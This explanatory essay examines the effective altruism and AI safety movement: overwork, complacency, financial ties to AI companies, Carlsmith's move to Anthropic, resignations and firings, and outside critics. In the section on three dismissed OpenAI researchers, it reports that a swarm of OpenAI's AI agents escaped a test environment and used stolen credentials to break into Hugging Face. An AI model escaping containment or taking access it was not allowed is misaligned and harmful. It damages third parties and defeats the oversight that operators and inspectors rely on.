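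Althaus and Tur defend dedication more directly, arguing that the world would probably be better if more people obsessed about doing good, and that most people care far too little. Intense concern for impact made some people willing to work on AI safety before it was respectable. Althaus and Tur also see a double standard. People feel sorry for a ballerina who ruins her knees by training too hard, but take an altruist's burnout as proof that her philosophy was wrong. Alterman's case is less clear than it looks, because he helped build things that other people kept using after he collapsed. He might have done less good at a gentler pace. But he nearly died, and he couldn't have known how many years he would lose.

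Distress may also be a reasonable response to the facts. We don't usually consider people ill for grieving after a school shooting in their town. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that one standard exercise for anxiety, in which patients weigh the evidence for and against their fear, doesn't help people who have already studied the evidence and found it alarming. However, he thinks constant vigilance is bad for body and mind even when the danger is real. He points out that Olympic athletes don't train at their limit every day, even if winning is all they care about.

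### Working without so much guilt or fear

Soares, who has no pension, also wrote one of the movement's best-known guides to working without guilt. In "Replacing Guilt", he suggests that people ask what would happen if they did or didn't do something, instead of telling themselves they "should" do it. He also advises them to decide how good a piece of work needs to be and then reach that standard with as little effort as possible. For example, an engineer who needs only a rough result can stop when she has one. In "Replacing Fear", the AI researcher Richard Ngo encourages people to act out of excitement rather than fear. His advice resembles Karnofsky's earlier case for excited altruism, but Ngo mainly addresses people who are already committed.

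Althaus and Tur recommend something similar, along with ordinary measures such as sleep, exercise and therapy. They also suggest, half-jokingly, that an altruist should hope to be the least impactful person in the world, because everyone else would then be doing even more good. If the engineer is upset that stronger applicants took the fellowships, she may discover that she wanted to save the world herself, as well as to see it saved. Althaus and Tur consider this perfectly human, and think that admitting it makes it easier to take oneself less seriously.

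Rethink Wellbeing runs therapy groups for effective altruists. In one year, participants estimated that their well-being rose by 16% and that they gained the equivalent of about eight extra hours of productive work a week. But people tend to join such groups when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway. The emphasis on productivity may attract people who would refuse help if it were only for their own sake, but it could also lead them to repeat Alterman's mistake of resting only in order to work.

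In *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026), Elias Schmied argues that people in AI safety have a reason to slow down even if their health isn't at risk. Because it is uncertain whether their work does more good than harm, they need to keep checking that it helps. But the harder they push towards a goal, the more they bend the evidence to justify it and the less time they have for doubts. Schmied thinks this matters much more in AI safety than in global health, where people can be fairly sure that they are helping.

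He quotes Karnofsky, who thinks the odds that his own work does good rather than harm are worse than 51 to 49. Suppose the engineer's project has odds of 51 to 49, and each unit of work does either one unit of good or one unit of harm. A hundred units of work then do two units of good on average. If she doubles her effort, she does four. If she instead uses ten of the hundred units to find a project with odds of 55 to 45, the other ninety do nine. The numbers are invented, and she might search and find nothing better. But when the odds are so close to even, a small improvement in judgement does more good than a lot of extra work.

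One reader objected that a group can reason well even if its members don't, as a court can reach the truth by listening to two biased lawyers. Schmied replied that people trying to improve the long-term future never get a verdict, so nothing forces them to drop a bad idea. Another reader noted that questioning one's own work is also a way of trying hard. Schmied doesn't claim to know how much less anyone should work, and he admires people who push themselves to the limit. He would admire them even more if they warned others that they themselves were working too hard to think clearly about their work.

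## Does taking a job or funding the field make people complacent?

People who work too hard may have no time to doubt their work, and others may stop doubting it because they feel better. Suppose the engineer gets an AI safety job after a year of asking herself what she could do about AI. Now that she has an answer, she may never ask whether the job helps.

Critics who worry about complacency make three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that people who have changed jobs or given money stop checking whether their work or donations do any good. The second is that voters and officials assume specialists are handling the problem. The third is that people in a field that depends on AI companies for jobs and money avoid opposing those companies.

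### People who stop checking

Few people in the field seem relaxed. In the survey Greenberg discussed, most respondents had trouble switching off after work. The experiments on moral licensing also give little reason to expect that one good deed makes people idle. But people who worry about whether they are good enough for their jobs may never question whether their work does any good.

The evidence that this happens is anecdotal. In the discussion under Eevee's *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), one participant described meeting a developer at a conference party who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable. The developer put the chance of doom at 50% but didn't seem to have thought much about safety. However, a conversation at a party is weak evidence of what someone has thought about, and the developer may not have wanted to defend his career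 to a stranger.

According to *The soul of EA is in trouble*, many people who used to call themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. The essay sums up their attitude as "They pointed us to the right problem – thanks; we'll take it from here". They may have carefully compared AI with malaria as a cause once and see no need to do it again. It would be more worrying if they also stopped comparing their own project with others in AI safety, where a project can fail for years without anyone noticing.

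Field-builders could find out how common this is by asking each recruit at the start what would persuade her that her work was useless. Two years later, they could ask whether that had happened and what she did about it.

### A public that thinks someone is dealing with it

Companies in other industries have long advertised good works to improve their image. The philosopher Alice Crary calls this reputation laundering and, in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy* (2026), gives the example of gas companies that trumpet their partnerships with conservationists. Critics of AI companies use "safety-washing" for safety work that makes a company look responsible without doing much to reduce the danger.

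Officials have sometimes praised safety work while giving it less attention. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, governments gave safety one paragraph in their joint statement. They commended the two earlier summits and the voluntary commitments companies had made there, then promised further work only on transparency and on risks to the accuracy of information. This looks like complacency, but France also wanted to promote its own AI industry, so officials may have used the earlier commitments as an excuse for a decision they would have made anyway.

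The public doesn't seem reassured. 80,000 Hours reports that AI is becoming more important to ordinary people faster than any other issue. Members of the Trump administration are also hardly leaving the problem to specialists they trust. The administration has attacked effective altruists for promoting "doom", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

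None of this rules out a smaller effect. People might be even more worried if the companies had no safety teams. A researcher could test this by showing half of a sample a description of a company's safety team, then asking everyone whether they support a law to restrict the company. If the description lowered support from 60% to 55%, about 1,500 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. The experiment would be cheap, and its result would matter to safety researchers at AI companies.

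### A field that needs the companies

On the day Anthropic went public, Connor Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies to oppose them, and too willing to let AI systems inherit the future. He wants humanists to take the lead instead.

The field has documented ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tallinn, whose fortunes supply two of the field's main funds, were early investors in the company, as was Bankman-Fried. Tallinn has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Shultz (2026) points out in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the listing made millionaires and billionaires of staff who are effective altruists or sympathise with the movement. Many groups in the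 field now hope for their donations.

Money can affect what people support even if they are honest. Suppose the engineer takes a job at an AI company and eventually owns $3 million of its shares. If a law that would make AI safer would also cut the share price by 20%, supporting it could cost her $600,000. A university researcher could support the same law without losing money.

Hiring can have a similar effect on a whole field without changing anyone's mind. Imagine 100 newcomers who are unsure about the companies. After a few years, half decide the companies do more good than harm and take well-paid jobs there. The other half decide the opposite and compete for a few badly paid posts at campaign groups, and most eventually leave the field. Ten years later, most of the experienced people whom journalists and governments consult approve of the companies, though everyone reached their opinion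 sincerely.

Some direct evidence of pressure inside a company comes from a former OpenAI employee quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. He said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through researchers' papers for anything unflattering, and that this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", since nobody wants to spend months on work they can't publish. He is a single anonymous source, but if he is right, counting the papers OpenAI blocked would understate the problem, because researchers never wrote the most awkward ones.

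Many people in the field who work outside the companies oppose them. In a survey of users of the movement's online forum, 60% wanted developers never to build AGI, to pause now, or to pause if AI crossed some threshold, while only 5% wanted to speed up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety culture is relatively strong, though inadequate. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he still criticised a leaked bill the company had drafted. It would have overridden so many state laws that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

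Holding an opinion takes less effort than acting on it. In 2025 a student complained that more than 700 people had attended an effective altruism conference while AI protests in San Francisco still drew fewer than 50. Some effective altruists do fund campaigns for an AI pause, and one said on the forum that he had given PauseAI $30,000. But PauseAI can expect little money from Anthropic's staff, and most of the field's other large donors have had a stake in the company.

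This supports a narrower charge than Williams's, that the ties probably make it harder to fund and staff a serious attempt to stop AI companies. They don't keep effective altruists from criticising those companies. Williams's charge about handing over the future is separate, because owning Anthropic shares doesn't determine whether someone would welcome a world run by AI. Studying whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, as MacAskill recommends, doesn't commit anyone to letting them take over.

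### Why Joe Carlsmith went to Anthropic

At the end of October 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had led research on the risks of advanced AI. He went to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. He explains his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, and concedes so much to the arguments against it that one reader took the essay for a full justification of not working at Anthropic.

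Carlsmith thinks there is at least a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic plays an important part in destroying it. He also thinks that no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He writes that in a wiser world, no company would be allowed to try, and he thinks the only good reason to try now is that somebody else may do it anyway.

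He is going mainly because this may be the most useful thing he can do. He thinks his background suits the work unusually well, and he wants to see up close how companies build these systems, after years of writing about it from a distance. He isn't confident that he is right, but he considers the idea plausible enough to test.

Carlsmith first grants that better instructions don't help with AI systems that disobey them, and that these systems may pose most of the danger. Writing "do not take over the world" at the top of the document is easy, but building a model that obeys is hard. But he argues that a model could also do terrible harm by following badly written instructions, much as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he wished for. He adds that many cases will fall somewhere between obedience and disobedience, and that good instructions may also make it harder for people to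 misuse AI.

A bigger objection is that Anthropic does more harm than good by adding to the race. Carlsmith thinks it probably does more good, because a careful company at the front can share research on the most advanced models, demonstrate dangers and press for regulation. He feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, but admits that this thought experiment could mislead him, since Anthropic's staff would be doing something else, perhaps something better. He is also wary of arguments that rely on the company making crippling commercial sacrifices. In any case, he thinks a person can do good work inside a harmful organisation.

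Some people would rather Carlsmith worked from outside the AI companies to restrain them. He agrees that restraint is extremely important, but he thinks somebody also has to learn how to make AI safe, because otherwise nobody would use the time gained from a pause. He has less of an answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, and he accepts that he is making this worse.

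Carlsmith also took precautions against complacency. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can publish anything else as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he can't write what he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or absorb a fall in the value of his shares. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would take shares at all, since he might one day have to advise that further training was unsafe.

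Carlsmith concedes that some risk of bias remains, but he has clearly not stopped asking whether his work helps. His essay doesn't list what Anthropic might do that would make him resign. He thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so. But he doesn't describe how he would recognise that time, and after several years among colleagues who saw no reason to stop, he might find it harder than he expects.

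### The argument that safety researchers do harm there

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), Remmelt Ellen objects to the companies' safety research as well as to the rest of their work. Ellen doubts that researchers can invent ways of containing AI as fast as their colleagues make it more complex. Ellen also argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning a model make it easier to sell. Competition puts pressure on everyone, and managers can order a safety researcher to work on a product. A serious-looking safety team also helps a company recruit idealistic staff, lobby politicians and win customers.

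The strength of the evidence varies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good example of a safety technique that also made chatbots commercially useful. Ellen's example of managers redirecting researchers is a rumour about Google DeepMind that he heard third-hand and says he can't confirm. He also doubts that safety research can ever catch up, but this is a prediction about an unsolved technical problem, and many researchers disagree with it.

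A reader objected that if a safety-minded person turns down the job, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the company will still advertise its safety team. Ellen answered that this treats a collective decision as an individual one, and that if the whole community refused these jobs and said why, it would warn the public that the companies had broken their side of the bargain.

Both sides can be right. Suppose 200 safety-minded people work at a company and each does one unit of good there. Their presence also reassures the government, so it doesn't pass a law that would have done 300 units of good. If one of them leaves, the world loses one unit and the government is still reassured. If all 200 leave, the world loses 200 units and gains 300. So each person does good by staying, even though the group does harm overall. If the law would have done only 100 units of good, or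 if the government would never have passed it, they should all stay. Since nobody has measured how much safety teams reassure governments, neither side can settle the question by pointing to the research those teams produce.

A PauseAI campaigner took the argument further by leaving the effective altruism forum. She had often told people they were deluded to think they could change an AI company from within, and decided she had been making the same mistake with effective altruism. From then on, she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI company, though they could still contact her to expose wrongdoing or get help leaving.

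Another critic compared AI with research on dangerous viruses. Effective altruists also fear engineered pandemics, but few have founded virology companies to handle pathogens more carefully than their competitors. The comparison is uncomfortable for anyone at Anthropic. A defender could reply that companies and governments weren't racing to make deadlier viruses, whereas several companies would build powerful AI with or without Anthropic. Carlsmith makes the same argument, but anyone in a race could use it to justify taking part.

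### One resignation and three dismissals

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Anthropic didn't immediately respond, but it had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

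Some people doubted the story that Coxon, a programmer, had suddenly become afraid of AI. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined either company, and that a network of effective altruists helped him plan the announcement. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fears seem sincere.

If Goertzel is right, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence that people become alarmed by what they see inside the companies, but stronger evidence that working there doesn't have to make them complacent. Coxon stayed worried for three years and then left two months before his shares vested.

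His case is less encouraging about influence from within. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a company builds a model's basic abilities from huge amounts of data. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) describes scaling up this kind of work as the activity most likely to speed up dangerous AI. He may have spent three years hastening what he feared, and his most visible contribution to safety came on the day he left. It is too early to say how much that contribution achieved. Sanders had already called for AI regulation, and the promised bill may never become law.

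A month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The researchers give a different account. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups,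 the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI didn't say what information it accused the three of mishandling. The company either punished people for helping an independent inspector, as the researchers' account implies, or enforced a rule that any company with secrets needs, as its own account implies. Either way, a cautious employee will probably share less, because she knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over what they shared with outsiders but doesn't know which information they weren't allowed to share. The researchers said they feared that news of their dismissal had already made people less willing to disagree openly.

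The dismissals also count against the idea that people at AI companies keep quiet. All three were doing work that an outsider could not have done, and they published their objections within days of losing their jobs. Speaking out may have been easier for them than for earlier staff. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and stopped only after a public outcry.

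### Does it help to condemn people who join?

Karnofsky thinks people inside a leading company can do things that outsiders can't, such as developing cheap safety measures that competitors might copy, trying out policies that governments could later make compulsory, and gathering data on what advanced AI can do. He isn't complacent about the overall situation. In a 2025 interview he said humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, and gave roughly even odds that things would turn out well anyway.

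In a few cases, staff have influenced their employers. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities got clarifications and commitments in return. Others left and used what they had learned in later work. Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance work, is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project. 80,000 Hours chose to list these successes, and it doesn't count the people who raised concerns without effect.

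Eevee asked effective altruists to stop criticising individuals who do safety work at these companies unless they ask for feedback. Outsiders rarely know why someone took a job, and nobody yet knows which approach to safety will work, so Eevee thinks people should be kind to anyone who is trying in good faith.

Most of the replies were critical. One reader asked whether the same rule would protect people who advertise cigarettes. He also pointed out that a habit of not questioning colleagues' jobs would have led people to trust the staff of FTX. If someone believes a friend's work endangers the world, telling her politely gives her information she may need, and her answer shows how carefully she has thought about it. Another reader warned that a company can call almost any job "safety" and then have the person work on whatever makes money.

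The argument against campaigns of public shame is stronger than the argument against honest conversations. Shame works best on people with a conscience, so a campaign might drive the most worried staff out of the companies and leave the rest in charge. Campaigners could also lose their best sources. If Goertzel is right that effective altruists helped Coxon, a movement that had cut him off three years earlier would have lost the chance to do so. The PauseAI campaigner tried to avoid this problem by offering to help anyone who wanted to leave, but people are less likely to confide in someone who has publicly written them off.

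### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours sums up its advice on these jobs as "it's complicated". It first published the advice in June 2023 and revised it substantially in August 2024, because events in between had made it more worried about the companies, according to 80000_Hours and Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*

80,000 Hours thinks some jobs in safety research, security and company policy are among the most useful anywhere, even at companies that make the world more dangerous overall. But it expects most jobs at these companies mainly to speed up AI. It generally advises against work where speeding up AI is a main effect, and it wants anyone who joins to be willing to leave.

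It rejects the excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway. A company hires an engineer because it expects her to be better than the runner-up. If the job is harmful, and she would do 100 units of harm where the runner-up would do 90, her taking it adds ten. It also says there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do just as much harm, as Bernard Williams argued with his example of George the chemist.

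The advice warns about "golden handcuffs", the pay and shares that keep some people in a job after they think they should leave. It also warns that colleagues may gradually persuade a newcomer to take the risks less seriously. These warnings are sensible, but readers can miss them. Ellen complained that people could click straight from the 80,000 Hours job board to a company's application form without reading any of this advice. He also objected to some of the jobs listed, such as prompt engineering and IT support. 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs he objected to, and replied that even a job outside safety could be the best next step for some people.

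By 2026, 80,000 Hours was also urging people already at these companies to use their influence while they have it. This advice can be hard to follow, because an employee who speaks up early may lose her access before the most important decisions, and one who waits for the right moment may never find it.

### How to tell useful work from reassurance

If a frontier AI company offers the engineer a job on its safety team, she can learn a lot by asking questions before she accepts. A donor can ask a research group or campaign similar questions.

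| Question | A good sign | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the work? | A regulator, an outside tester or another company has changed something because of it | It appears mostly in advertising and recruitment |
| What has the safety team changed? | Staff can name a release that it delayed or altered | Nobody can think of one |
| Can researchers publish bad news? | They have published results that embarrassed the company | They avoid topics that reviewers might block |
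| Can outsiders check the work? | Independent testers choose what to examine | The company chooses what they see and can end their access |
| Can staff afford to leave? | They could live without their shares | They have taken on a mortgage that relies on them |
| Has the group ever opposed a donor? | It did so publicly and carried on | It has never disagreed with one |

No single answer is decisive, because a good safety team may never delay a release if it fixes problems early, and a company can publish one embarrassing result to make the rest look trustworthy. The questions about the work are more informative than those about attitudes, because sincere people can do useless work. For a donor, the question about outside checks may be the most valuable, since it doesn't rely on people judging their own usefulness.

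Donors can also make it easier for groups to be honest. Suppose a group spends $2 million a year, gets $1.2 million of it from Anthropic staff and has $600,000 in reserve. If it criticises the company and those donors leave, its reserve will cover the lost donations for six months. If the donors have promised to keep giving for a year after they decide to stop, the group has eighteen months to replace them. Groups that advise governments on AI might refuse large gifts from the industry, and donors without ties to AI companies could fund work that criticises those companies.

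The engineer can protect herself in a similar way. Before she starts, she could write down what the company would have to do to make her resign, such as breaking a published safety commitment or stopping her from talking to an inspector. She could give the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI and agree to review it together every six months. Even without understanding machine learning, the friend could notice if she started making excuses for something she had promised to quit over.

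## What do critics outside the movement say about the alarm?

Most of the people who complain that AI safety makes its recruits overwork, or lets them relax, are worried about AI themselves. Other critics object to the alarm itself. Some say it draws attention and money away from the harm AI already does, and that the people who raise it have become too insular to notice their own mistakes. Others doubt effective altruists' motives and accuse them of using charity for the poor as bait or of running a political campaign in disguise.

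### Do present harms lose out?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in 2022 that donors who feared an AI apocalypse were making AI more harmful. They had backed companies that promised to build AGI safely, including OpenAI, which had set off a race to build ever larger language models. The resulting models spread disinformation and stereotypes. The funding also attracted researchers. FTX's Future Fund sponsored an academic workshop on AI safety that offered $100,000 in prizes for the best papers, an amount Gebru had not seen in any discipline. She preferred projects like Te Hiku Media's, which built language technology to revive the Māori language and licensed its data so that Māori would benefit first.

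AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, objects to how longtermists calculate risk. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks matter. But they argue that once someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, no present harm can matter as much, including human rights violations. They add that the 1% is only an opinion about something that has never happened. They also suspect that longtermists favour dangers with short, simple causes over those with longer chains of causes. For example, human rights abuses could erode democracy, and countries might then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. Müller and Spielkamp find this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, but concede that research is needed to find out how common the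 bias is.

This is a good objection to calculations that count trillions of future people. It is much weaker against Nanda's argument, which doesn't rely on such calculations, though he still has to defend his probability estimate.

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* wanted people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to them. Their complaint implies that hearing about extinction makes people care less about biased or misused AI, and two political scientists have tested whether it does.

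In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments on 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. The participants were American, except for 1,500 in Britain. Some read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes in the first experiment, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter in the second, and all three in the third.

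The table compares people who read about existential risk with people who read nothing. "Unclear" marks differences that could easily be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of things they tested.

| What participants rated | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
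| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |

Only the −0.42 result supports the critics, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than an existential catastrophe. As *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* points out, Hoes called the fear of extinction "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, so she is very unlikely to have wanted to defend the people who warn of it.

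But a participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, while a foundation with $10 million has to choose how to divide it among them. Reading five headlines is also very different from following years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which were the main subjects of Gebru's complaint.

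The limited evidence on funding doesn't show an obvious loss for work on AI's current harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $200,000 in 2020. In August 2023, three months after the heads of AI companies signed the statement about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. They might have given even more without the warnings about extinction. But if Dustin Moskovitz, who funds AI safety, had never worried about AI, he would more likely have bought bednets than paid for research on biased algorithms, so the people who lost out may be children at risk of malaria.

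Officials' time is harder to share. When Britain held its AI safety summit in November 2023, three of its four discussions of risk were about catastrophic dangers, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Müller and Spielkamp add that a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows the movement had access, but Müller and Spielkamp don't identify anything the senator neglected as a result. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued just before the British summit, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the larger dangers.

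### Was charity for the poor a bait?

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt believes that effective altruism's leaders cared most about AI from the beginning. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, she argues that they advertised malaria nets because the public would understand them, then steered recruits towards AI. She draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who describes a public-facing movement concerned with poverty and a core concerned with existential risk.

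Her best evidence is what members wrote on their own forums. In 2011 an influential member of Giving What We Can told a high-school student that the organisation later called 80,000 Hours was right to talk publicly about "lives saved" and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that other causes mattered to him only because they brought more people to "the actual plot". The blogger Scott Alexander, who supports AI safety charities, thought in 2015 that their supporters should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Another blogger complained in 2017 that some people who wrote introductory articles about global poverty gave only to MIRI. A man who joined in 2016 was happy with the priorities he found inside the movement, but said its communication somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church".

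These posts show that several influential people played down what they cared about most, but they don't establish Weiss-Blatt's conclusion that the founders planned from day one to mislead donors. Yudkowsky was building his own institute before effective altruism had a name. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that newcomers often start with poverty or animals and are later convinced by the arguments about existential risk, which could simply describe people changing their minds. In 2019, one of the movement's own guides advised members to name a wide range of causes, because mentioning only uncontroversial ones could feel like a bait and switch.

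The amount donated to global health is also evidence against the claim that the cause is a front for recruiting people into AI work. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, says global health has received much more money than AI for many years (eNCA, 2026, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*). Peter Singer writes that donors have directed $1.4 billion through evaluators such as GiveWell, enough to save an expected 340,000 lives (Singer, 2026, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*). Still, some leaders could have seen poverty as a way to recruit people while most donors took it seriously, and Robinson's comparison may not hold much longer because Coefficient Giving's AI budget is growing so fast.

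The charge fits recruitment in the 2010s better than recruitment now, because newcomers like our engineer start with videos and courses that are openly about AI. It would still apply to a general effective altruism group that sent students to 80,000 Hours without mentioning its preference for AI.

### Is the alarm a political campaign?

In September 2026, after several leaders of AI companies called for slower development, the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and one of his under secretaries called its ideology dangerous. Forlini explains that the administration fears it will lose ground to China and the stock market will fall if AI slows down. On this account, officials are attacking a small movement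 to discredit a much wider fear about AI before it leads to legislation.

Trump administration officials were casting effective altruists as the enemy, Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, says groups linked to the movement belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation, and that Trump called the idea of AI taking over a hoax. A memo by one of Trump's political advisers, which circulated in the White House, accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over families". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) notes that the memo named Dario Amodei as one of the people who built the network, though he says he isn't a member.

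The movement also has critics on the left. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Trump's allies think effective altruists want to hold AI companies back, while Gyauch-Lewis thinks they serve the companies' owners. Both sides can find examples, since some members build AI and others campaign to stop it. This division makes it harder to believe that the whole movement is following one plan.

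The *Stanford Review*, a student paper, claims to have found such a plan. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of automated AI research. The *Review*'s article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), traces staff and donor links between effective altruism and the two nonprofits that helped with the letter. One nonprofit leader's links include an account on the movement's forum, a talk at its 2016 conference and a job at Longview.

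These links make it likely that people sympathetic to the movement helped organise the letter. They don't show that anyone staged a crisis, because OpenAI's own agents caused the incident. Advisers had also recommended responding quickly, telling people in policy to prepare for moments when events move fast.

Goertzel makes a similar claim about Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic, which he thinks was part of "a well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". He reports that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two of the movement's funds. In 2022 Coxon received a scholarship from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, though Goertzel describes the figure, $20,159, as "online gossip". If these details are right, Coxon probably shared the movement's fears before he worked on large language models, but they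 aren't evidence that anybody else planned his announcement.

Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks Coxon was "totally unaware of what was going to come". He says researchers had quit over safety before with little effect, but the Hugging Face incident and AI's results in mathematics had made the public more willing to listen. Lambert was writing only two days after the resignation and couldn't know what Coxon was thinking either. Messages or drafts from before 8 September would be much better evidence than a list of old grants.

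Even if Goertzel and Wang are right, planning a campaign isn't dishonest. Trade unions and AI companies plan campaigns too. Effective altruists would be dishonest if they hid who was paying for the campaign or said things they didn't believe.

### Why does AI safety remind people of a religion?

The AI professor David Krueger told *Transformer* that until recently most academics dismissed people who worried about extinction as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared the reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". *The New York Post* has called effective altruism a "wacky cult". In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls it a dangerous cult.

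Effective altruism resembles a cult in some ways. Members warn that the world may end, many pledge a tenth of their income, and a few, like Tyler Alterman, have given up nearly everything else for the movement. But unlike most cults, it has no leader, and its members argue in public about whether its main beliefs are true. The people who run its organisations also disagree about how much it should focus on AI.

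The complaint that the field is insular is more precise than the comparison to religion, and Transformer supports it with more evidence. AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often work with, live with and date one another. A small group of donors pays for much of their training. Many of them share research on the Alignment Forum, a website where even professional alignment researchers must earn the trust of existing members before they can join. Krueger found that one reason researchers gave for not publishing at academic conferences was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to AI safety sometimes reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with academic work.

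Researchers in a closed group are more likely to make the same mistake. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a flaw in a paper. If they judge independently, all five will miss it about once in 400 times. If they all learned from the same few blog posts and tend to miss the same things, all five could miss it close to 30% of the time.

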